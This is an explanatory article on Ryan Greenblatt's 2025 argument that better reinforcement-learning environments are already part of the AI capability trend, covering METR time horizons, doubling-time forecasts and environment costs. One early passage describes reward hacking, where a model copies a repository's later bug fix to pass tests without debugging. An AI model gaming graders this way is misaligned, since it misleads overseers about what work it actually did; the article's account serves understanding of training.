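# Ryan Greenblatt on whether better reinforcement-learning environments will bring jumps in AI capability

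## What was expected of reinforcement learning in 2025, and what Greenblatt had concluded by August

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that score well. In language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, RL follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. AI companies came to rely heavily on RL after o1, a late-2024 model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. RL on this scale needs many environments, each made up of a task, the setting in which the model works on it, and a grader that scores the result. Many environments were poor, and some observers expected better ones to bring a sudden gain in AI capability. In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt disputed this, arguing that improvements of the same kind had already produced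 the existing trend in AI capability.

Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation he had joined in December 2021. His background is in machine learning, mathematics, software engineering and trading.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a real chance that RL would make AI progress very fast within months. By August, he mostly no longer thought so.

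### How a model learns from an environment

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the basic training cycle. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, then makes separate attempts, called rollouts. A grader, usually a test program or another language model working from a marking scheme, scores each rollout. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever the high-scoring rollouts had in common more likely.

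An environment for fixing a software bug holds a copy of a code repository at a point when some of its tests fail, along with an operating system and the tools a programmer would use. The model gets a prompt to fix the bug, then reads and edits files and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs the tests to check that the ones that failed now pass and the ones that passed still do. Because no human has to read the code, this is an easy-to-verify task, which is a large part of why coding, along with mathematics, came first.

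The grader is also the source of most problems. A repository's history often includes the maintainers' later fix for the bug. A model that copies this fix passes every test without debugging anything, and the training update then reinforces the habit of looking for the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the main mark of a good environment. Ordinary bugs are common too. Some environments imitate a website or an office program for a model to practise on, and one lab researcher complained that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful.

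Even with a perfect grader, a model can learn nothing from a task that is too hard or too easy. Some widely used RL algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compare rollouts of the same task. In the simplest version, each rollout's credit is its own score minus the group's average. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a fraction p of the rollouts succeed, each success gets a credit of 1 − p and each failure gets −p. When all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, about 27% of batches of 64 rollouts contain no successes, so the model learns nothing from them.

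A good collection of tasks needs a range of difficulty, because as the model improves, tasks it used to fail come within reach and tasks that used to be useful become trivial. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate nears 70%. The collection also needs a range of subjects. Mathematics problems are easy to produce, but one founder of an environment company said they transfer less well to other abilities. Barber and Denain conclude that without diverse, high-quality environments, extra computing power for RL risks being largely wasted. Many of their interviewees sell environments and have an interest in stressing quality, but the point about difficulty follows from the arithmetic alone.

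### How METR measures progress

Greenblatt's forecasts about RL measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Writing a script to convert data between formats took a skilled human 56 minutes, while speeding up a financial back-testing tool with custom graphics-chip code counts as an eight-hour task. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the professionals who succeeded. Researchers estimated the rest.

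AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, β describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. For an 80% success rate, β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor that depends on β. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

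Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about 104 days, but on very little data. Anyone extrapolating in the spring of 2025 therefore had to choose between a doubling time of seven months and one of roughly four months.

METR (2026) defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of sequential human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, and warns that this is not the length of time for which the AI can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results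 on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. RL works best under these conditions, so a burst of progress from RL on coding should have shown up on METR's tasks if it showed up anywhere.

### Why a jump seemed plausible

The case for very fast progress in 2025 began with o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, announced in December 2024. OpenAI reported using ten times as much computing power for o3's RL as for o1's, and performance improved greatly. RL still used little of AI companies' computing power, so they could repeat the increase. Greenblatt also thought that OpenAI might have concentrated on problems a model answers in one go, and might not yet have tried hard at agentic software engineering, where a model works with tools over many steps. If so, applying the same method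 to programming could bring rapid gains. Larger pretraining runs might also help, since the disappointing ones might have failed for accidental reasons that the companies could fix.

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025), Greenblatt estimated how much further RL could be scaled up on the hardware AI companies already had. He guessed that o3's RL run had used about as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, measured in chip time to account for RL's lower efficiency. The existing hardware would allow a run about 30 times larger than o3's. If compute increases tenfold with each generation of reasoning models, that is one and a half more generations, which he called "o4.5".

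He thought the number of useful environments was limiting RL at that point, and he expected the companies to build enough of them to catch up with the available compute fairly soon. He also expected returns to continue for a while, with performance on agentic software engineering rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute over at least the next two or three orders of magnitude. A thirtyfold increase is only about one and a half orders of magnitude, so on these guesses the companies would run out of spare compute before the returns ran out, and progress might then slow for lack of chips.

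Greenblatt labelled these as guesses because OpenAI had not published the size of o3's run. The May post also leaves open who or what makes the environments, which the environment question depends on. If companies mostly pay people to build them by hand, a shortage of labour will slow RL down, but if AI systems or ordinary programs can generate them in bulk, RL can keep growing. Reward hacking might slow the work in either case. Some researchers also held that RL mainly draws out abilities a model already has from pretraining, in which case the gains could stop early.

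Greenblatt also observed in the post that the trend on METR's chart had stayed surprisingly smooth even though AI companies had shifted much of their effort from pretraining to RL, which counts against expecting a jump. He took this as a sign that performance trends can continue while the sources of progress change, an idea close to his September argument.

### The August update

Doubts about fast progress had grown before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than the fast-progress view implied, and OpenAI had released nothing much better at programming than o3. Shortly before the release, Greenblatt gave a median forecast of 2.75 hours for GPT-5's 50% horizon and said that a horizon above six hours would be a jump well above trend. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%.

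Later in August, he explained what this meant for his forecasts in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work.) If progress in 2025 had been very fast, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of that. The companies had scaled RL up a great deal, and several had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but there had been no very large jump in capability.

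Progress had still been quick. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, making 2025 around 50% faster than the historical rate. But he noted that the figures also fit a single bump when o3 was released, followed by a pace closer to the historical one. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years or so, which is faster than the long-run trend but slower than 2025 had been up to then.

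Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% reliability was 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching one month would take a 73-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that is about 2.9 years, which would put a one-month horizon in the middle of 2028. Greenblatt cared more about 80% reliability, since he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at about that level. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 26 minutes, so reaching one month would take a 385-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. At the same rate, that is four years, the figure he gave.

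| Starting point (GPT-5) | Doublings to 167 hours | Years at 135 days each | Years at 170 days | Years at 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 2 h 17 min | 6.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 80% horizon, 26 min | 8.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The date at which the horizon reaches one month depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon, which is uncertain. When METR (2026) re-estimated GPT-5 on a larger set of tasks, its 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. A later correction described by METR (2026) lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Starting from 214 minutes instead of 137 brings the one-month date forward by less than four months, whereas shortening the doubling time from 210 days to 135 brings it forward by more than fifteen.

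A worse problem is that nobody can yet measure a one-month horizon. Greenblatt suspected that METR's tasks stop being informative at around eight hours, so his longer figures refer to an imagined extension of the same task set. He was also not very confident in extrapolating over four years, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period, while progress might become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting faster progress, gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would halve the average doubling time before the horizon reached one month. Greenblatt put the chance at 10 or 15%.

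Greenblatt was forecasting the full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do essentially all the research and engineering that improves AI. The one-month mark was only a stage on the way there. His median estimate for getting from one-month tasks at 80% reliability to full automation of research engineering was about two years. He guessed that getting from there to all of AI R&D would take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these to the four years of extrapolation gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

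He lowered his probabilities accordingly. His estimate for full automation by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% at the start of 2025 to about 15%, and his estimate for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. The 2029 estimate fell more because it had depended on unusually fast growth. To reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability even by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Steady progress could still be enough for full automation by the later date, and there the record of 2025 was mixed evidence, since another year of fast growth was also a reason to trust the trend for longer.

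One reader of the post asked whether this was too much to conclude from a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run and kept its strongest work for later. The objection is fair against any judgement about what OpenAI could do, and Greenblatt himself thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors. But it weakens the overall update less, because that also drew on the earlier Claude releases and on eight months in which no company had produced the jump. He now thought full automation before 2028 would most likely require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend, rather than steady, fast progress with mostly known methods.

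## The September 2025 argument that better environments are already part of the trend

One response to Greenblatt's August post was that AI companies hadn't yet scaled up RL properly. They had multiplied the computing power but trained on poor environments, because they couldn't find enough decent ones quickly. Once they had good ones, which might not take long, capabilities would jump. Greenblatt answered in September in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He agreed that environments would get much better and that this would matter a lot, but he doubted that it would bring above-trend progress, meaning capability growth clearly faster than an extrapolation of the recent rate.

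### The case for a jump

The best-developed case for a jump had appeared in June, when Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compared the state of RL to language modelling before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, getting the best results meant pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it for each task. Scaling up pretraining was enough to let GPT-3 pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage, because companies train on a small number of specialised environments and the resulting skills break down outside them. They argue that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never seen.

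If this is right, extrapolating from models trained on narrow environments would miss the gain, because a wider range of environments would change how well a model's skills transfer as well as how many skills it has.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that an RL run using as much compute as frontier pretraining would need tasks representing roughly 10,000 years of such work. They propose a shortcut called "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing program from a detailed specification and a grader compares the copy's behaviour with the original's. Plenty of software already exists to copy, though they admit that writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering. Their company, Mechanize, builds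 RL environments, so it benefits if AI companies accept this argument.

### Why Greenblatt expected the trend to hold

In reply, Greenblatt says he expects that a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 came from companies acquiring better environments. He argues that further improvements of this kind are therefore "priced in", meaning that extrapolating the trend already accounts for them.

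Suppose, as a made-up example, that better environments supplied 30% of recent progress. For overall progress to run 50% faster with everything else unchanged, their contribution would have to become about 2.7 times as large. Companies were already replacing bad environments with good ones, so they would have to do it nearly three times as fast. The post gives no figure for the real share, and its claim about 2024 and 2025 is an inference, since companies reveal little about their environments.

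Greenblatt argues more generally that a steady technological trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, some of them fairly large. The people working on each advance see it as big enough to beat the trend, but the trend is made up of such advances, and progress would have slowed without them. So an insider's excitement about a new method is weak evidence of acceleration. A lack of exciting methods would be a bad sign, because the trend needs a constant supply of them. He thinks new methods have kept coming because the effort going into AI has grown exponentially.

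The history of language models gives this some support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, was worth as much as a sevenfold increase in training compute. But that was only about 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The rate of progress didn't clearly fall afterwards, because other advances kept it up.

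A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), fits this argument less well. In small-scale experiments, it found that a handful of changes accounted for most of the measured gains, while many contributed little. Progress is less steady when it comes from a few big advances than when it comes from many. If advances of equal size arrive at random, annual progress typically varies around its mean by about 20% when there are 25 advances a year on average, and by 50% when there are four. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on there being a fairly large number of sizeable advances, and nobody has counted them for RL.

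A reader's comment on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) suggests how smooth progress can feel like a series of jumps. The reader proposed that for every codebase, some model is the first one reliable enough to help. At the reader's workplace, that model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models felt less impressive even though they were better. Other programmers in the discussion disagreed about whether GPT-5 was far ahead of Anthropic's models or well behind them.

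Greenblatt expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, though they probably won't be the most important factor. He concedes that progress could run above trend if someone finds a much better way of making environments, and that advances could also run out. The apparent exponential could be the early part of an S-shaped curve, or growth could become superexponential. He stresses that progress on the current trend is already fast.

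Another commenter questioned whether the trend is reliable enough to support this argument, because METR's line is noisy, covers only about two years if one ignores GPT-2 and GPT-3, and is not a great measure of what people care about. Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a much more reliable trend. These weaknesses are a good reason for wide error bars, but they aren't evidence for a jump. The commenter thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up.

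### How often a trend breaks

Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in AI's trend in about 20 years. One is deep learning at substantial scale, starting with AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The other is, he says, "maybe" the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. That suggests about one break every ten years, though he would also accept one every seven or 20 years.

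He doesn't turn these rates into probabilities, but if breaks arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Over three years, one break per decade gives about 26%, one per 20 years gives 14% and one per seven years gives 35%. This range is too narrow, because with two breaks in 20 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate gives a three-year chance of anywhere from 4% to 66%.

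These figures cover breakthroughs of every kind. If one in four came from better environments, the 26% would fall to about 7%. A commenter also pointed out that both of Greenblatt's examples depended heavily on hardware. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, and large-scale pretraining used thousands of them linked together. That would make a breakthrough from better environments even less likely, though two examples are weak evidence.

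Whether RL itself belongs on the list is a harder problem for him. He thinks RL and reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025, but not a massive break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onwards. On three of the four, including METR's time horizon, the curve that predicted best gave reasoning models a separate line, with a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its own index of general capability since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

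"Somewhat above trend" seems to understate that acceleration. Counting RL as a third break in 20 years would raise the chance of a break within three years to 36%, near the top of Greenblatt's range. However, the three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL works best, and the fourth did not accelerate. Reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer, so RL may not explain all of the acceleration.

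The base rate also doesn't fully support Greenblatt's claim, because he counts massive breaks, while his opponents need only above-trend progress. A speed-up the size of 2025's would be enough for them, and by his own account the closest precedent, the first big scale-up of RL, probably produced one. He partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says one should give some probability to above-trend progress whenever a salient advance looks as if it could be a very big deal. He did so at the start of 2025, but thinks the probability he gave was too high.

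### Whether companies started late

Greenblatt then answers four counterarguments. One is that companies had only recently begun to improve their environments, so better environments can't have driven much of the progress so far, and most of the gain is still to come. He replies that companies have to take the extra effort from other work. If that work was nearly as useful, total progress barely changes. He adds that such shifts in priorities have always helped drive the trend.

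How much a shift in research effort speeds up progress depends on how much more productive the new work is than the old. If a company moves a tenth of its research effort to work that is 20% more productive, its total progress rises by 2%. If the new work is five times as productive, total progress rises by 40%. Greenblatt accepts that environments could be a much better use of resources than anything else, but he calls this a specific hypothesis with little public evidence for it.

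One commenter compared this reasoning to the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, and doubted that it applies to companies short of people and of ways to test ideas. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because such a company can go a long time without pursuing a large available gain.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, expected companies to become good at RL on checkable tasks in 2026 or 2027, by analogy with how long OpenAI's competitors took to catch up on chatbots. After OpenAI showed what chatbots could do, Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up, and Google took more than two years to produce a model credibly at the frontier. The interviews by Barber and Denain fit a slow start. In January 2026, environment builders still said their main bottleneck was maintaining quality while increasing volume, and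 that managing experts was harder than finding them.

Both points suggest that much of the value of better environments had yet to be realized in September 2025. They are weaker evidence about how suddenly it would arrive. Nesov's examples are of companies catching up with a leader, which doesn't advance the frontier, and problems of management and quality control tend to be solved gradually.

### AI systems that build environments

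Another route to a jump is a feedback loop, in which better models build better environments, which then train better models. Greenblatt doesn't expect this loop to start suddenly at some critical level of ability, because AI systems can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones mostly alone. He already expected that help to have an effect, probably a substantial one. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. To do the same work, a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he put at maybe three years away. This agrees with his August forecast, since going from GPT-5's 26 minutes to 24 hours takes 5.8 doublings, or 2.7 years at 170 days each.

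A toy model shows both the appeal of his view and its limit. Suppose each gain in capability lets AI build environments that add a further fraction r of that gain. The total is then 1/(1 − r) times the original gain. Feedback adds 11% to the original gain at r = 0.1 and 43% at r = 0.3, and doubles it at r = 0.5. If r rises slowly, progress therefore speeds up gradually for a long while, then very steeply as r approaches 1. Greenblatt does not estimate what r was at the time.

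A reader at Redwood Research asked why Greenblatt didn't give this channel more weight when he expected substantial gains from automation. Another reader objected that building environments is a central part of AI R&D and, together with data, makes up perhaps a third of the work. These are good objections. The trend already includes past help from AI, but if AI does a growing share of the work and does it faster, the trend should steepen even without a threshold.

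Later work suggests that models can build environments in quantity without a 24-hour horizon, the ability to work reliably through a full day's task, because the work can be split into short steps. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model writes installation instructions for each, and a program then checks that at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, which leaves about 21,000 usable tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with databases for models to work in, sending any code that failed to run back to a language model along with the error. Some systems in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) divide the job among several AI agents, with one building the environment, another writing the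 tests and a third describing the problem.

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) argues that bulk generation has moved the bottleneck from the number of environments to what each one contains. Greenblatt made a related point in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE is software engineering). He wrote that it isn't very easy to check whether an environment is reasonable, so AI can't simply try again until it gets one right. But he added that it was unclear how much harm a large share of flawed environments would do. If they do little harm, quantity could matter more than his September argument assumed.

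### Botched training runs

Greenblatt thinks companies will always botch their training runs to some extent, which counts against the idea that progress will speed up once they stop. They get only one or a few attempts at the largest scale, often on a new cluster of chips, and by the time they have learned to train well at one scale, they are moving to the next.

Greenblatt also tries to set an upper limit on the gain from fixing mistakes. He finds it hard to imagine a gain larger than a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in how efficiently companies use it. His reason is that a company with such problems could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved them. A fourfold increase is equal to only about half a year of progress.

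If half a year of extra progress all arrived within twelve months, progress that year would be 50% above trend, about the same excess that Greenblatt saw in 2025. At 170 days per doubling, the extra half year would roughly double the time horizon. The half-year ceiling holds only if companies notice their mistakes and smaller runs avoid them. A flaw that nobody has spotted, or one that affects runs of every size, could hold progress back by more than that.

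OpenAI may have had a serious problem of this kind. According to Kourabi and Patel, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from RL and other later training. They wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had since fixed its pretraining and would progress faster. That supports the counterargument, but the 18 months also illustrate Greenblatt's general point, since one source of progress failed at a leading company and another took its place.

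### The Mathematical Olympiad result

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students that requires written proofs. The result was rumoured to come from a big internal advance in verification, the grading of answers that no simple program can check. If that advance also worked outside mathematics, developers could use RL on many more kinds of task.

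Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering. Tests can already grade much of that work, so better grading of proofs wouldn't obviously help. It might help with qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether code is clean and easy to understand. He also noted that OpenAI had reasons to hype the result, and that Google DeepMind had done similarly well, probably without the same method.

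The reply holds for the capability he chose to track, but it depends heavily on that choice. METR's tasks are mostly scored automatically, so an advance that made RL useful for loosely graded work could change a great deal while barely affecting the time horizon. Nesov thought the Olympiad results suggested that models could in principle do far better on informally graded tasks than they did in practice at the time, and that some of that gap might close in 2026 and 2027.

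### What would count against the argument

The claim that better environments are already "priced in" can fit any outcome, because if progress speeds up, one can redraw the trend to include the faster rate. It is testable only against a rate fixed beforehand. Greenblatt had given one in August, a doubling every 170 days.

Even so, a modest speed-up would be hard to detect. If time horizons double every 170 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, they will reach about 10 hours after a year. Doubling every 135 days would give about 15 hours, and doubling every 100 days would give about 29 hours. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 was about four times the lower end, so one new model's result couldn't distinguish the first two cases. Several models in a row near the 100-day path would be strong evidence that progress had been faster than the forecast.

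That still wouldn't show that environments were responsible. The clearest test would be to train copies of one pretrained model on old and new environments, using the same amount of RL compute for each, and compare the results. A gain equivalent to much more than a fourfold increase in effective compute would suggest that the old environments had been limiting progress to an unusual degree. AI companies can run this comparison, but outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as abilities that improve sharply soon after companies build environments for them while other abilities stay on trend.

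The argument would also fail if environments stopped improving and progress continued at the same pace without another advance making up the difference, because better environments then couldn't have been an important part of the trend.

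## What good environments cost and what more reinforcement learning buys

Greenblatt expected environments to get much better partly because AI companies could easily afford it. In the September post for Redwood Research, he put OpenAI's 2025 spending at around $30 billion and Anthropic's at perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of those sums is $1.5 billion and $300 million, so he considered $1 billion a plausible environment budget for a large company. That budget would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000.

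A hundred dollars pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time, but engineers often build similar environments in batches, so a lot of work can go into each batch. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for about 40 times as many.

### The cost of training on one task

Greenblatt also compared the price of an environment with the cost of the computing power used to train on it. He guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a company might run 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He thought it could be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on building the task.

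The founders of Mechanize had reached a higher figure in August, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They started from the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from Grok 4, because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell output at that price. Rollouts on frontier RL tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the founders expected 500,000 within a year, or $7.50 per rollout. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run costs $480 per task, and using the task five times brings the total to $2,400.

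They predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a cheap, uninformative task would waste the expensive compute spent on it. This argument is also Mechanize's sales pitch.

| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts per task | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
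| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens at a third of the list price | $0.50 | 320 | $160 |

Mechanize's 320 rollouts fall within Greenblatt's range, so the disagreement is about the price of each rollout. When a reader pointed this out, Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks, most of which don't need so many tokens. He added that list prices can easily be three times what the compute costs the company. With both corrections applied, the estimate in the last row of the table is in the middle of his range. He agreed that the gap was much smaller for the hardest software tasks.

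Greenblatt also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, and possibly less. They have an established way to buy more chips, but no comparable way to buy more good environments quickly. A tenth of $160 is $16 per task, which might pay for automatic generation but not for much human work. On his view, expensive hand-built tasks would therefore be a minority.

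Another reader at Redwood Research thought Greenblatt's compute estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might have 100 steps with 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in total. But a step normally covers many tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses 768 rollouts per step in its standard set-up, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. At that rate, a problem would have to come up 625 times to receive 10,000 rollouts.

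### What companies paid

Barber and Denain found in January 2026 that tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Mechanize had forecast a "few thousand dollars" within one year, so five months into that forecast, its figure was just above the usual range.

The setting can cost much more than the task. A coding environment often contains a single task, but a copy of an office program can support hundreds. Kourabi and Patel give a typical price of $20,000 for a copy of a website, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, these prices come to about $67 and $1,000 per task, not including the cost of writing the tasks. A customer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

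The largest reported budget for environments matches Greenblatt's figure. According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. No confirmed spending figure has followed. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

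Spending $1 billion in a year would also have been difficult. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and it would take 250 year-long contracts at $1 million a quarter to reach that total. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that specialise in environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees. Larger data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments, and AI companies were building more of their own, but quality control still limited how much builders could sell.

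The tasks were also getting harder to build. Customers had begun asking for coding environments with the issue trackers and editors that programmers use at work, and for office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Preventing reward hacking still took many rounds of checking, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

Later in 2026, larger companies began buying the companies that build environments. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that the data supplier Mercor had bought an environment company in July. In August, Dina (2026) relayed in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in April, according to the Chinese news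 site ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Under the deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and get non-exclusive use of its technology. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

Dwarkesh Patel, a technology podcaster whom ifeng lists among Mechanize's investors, took the price as a sign that expert human data drives AI progress. Greenblatt disagreed in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026). He guessed that companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, and argued that by the same reasoning compute matters far more. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only 1.5% of GDP.

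The oil comparison shows that a small expense can be essential, but not how much a company gains by doubling that expense, which was the subject of Greenblatt's claim. He thought removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would make little difference, because environments had improved since 2024 mainly through better knowledge of what to build and heavy use of AI labour. The Mechanize deal is compatible with this, since about $43 million per employee looks more like a price for know-how than for a stock of tasks.

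### Returns to more compute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, about 100 times more RL compute raised o1's score from roughly 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. The score therefore rose about half as steeply with RL compute as with thinking time, and Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

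These readings are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. Straight lines through the quoted scores give a factor somewhere between 4,000 and 7,500. Ord also estimates, in a figure Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. That estimate is much less reliable, because it converts pretraining into thinking time and then thinking time into RL, using different sources for each step.

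The cost argument is stronger. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total training cost. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought most leading companies were close to that point and had about one cheap tenfold increase left.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason for the poor returns. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a score. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information on average, when the model passes half the time, and only 0.14 bits at a 2% pass rate. Tasks better matched to the model's ability could therefore provide up to seven times as much information from the same number of rollouts, though a training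 algorithm may not turn all of it into ability.

Khatri and colleagues studied returns under more controlled conditions, using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

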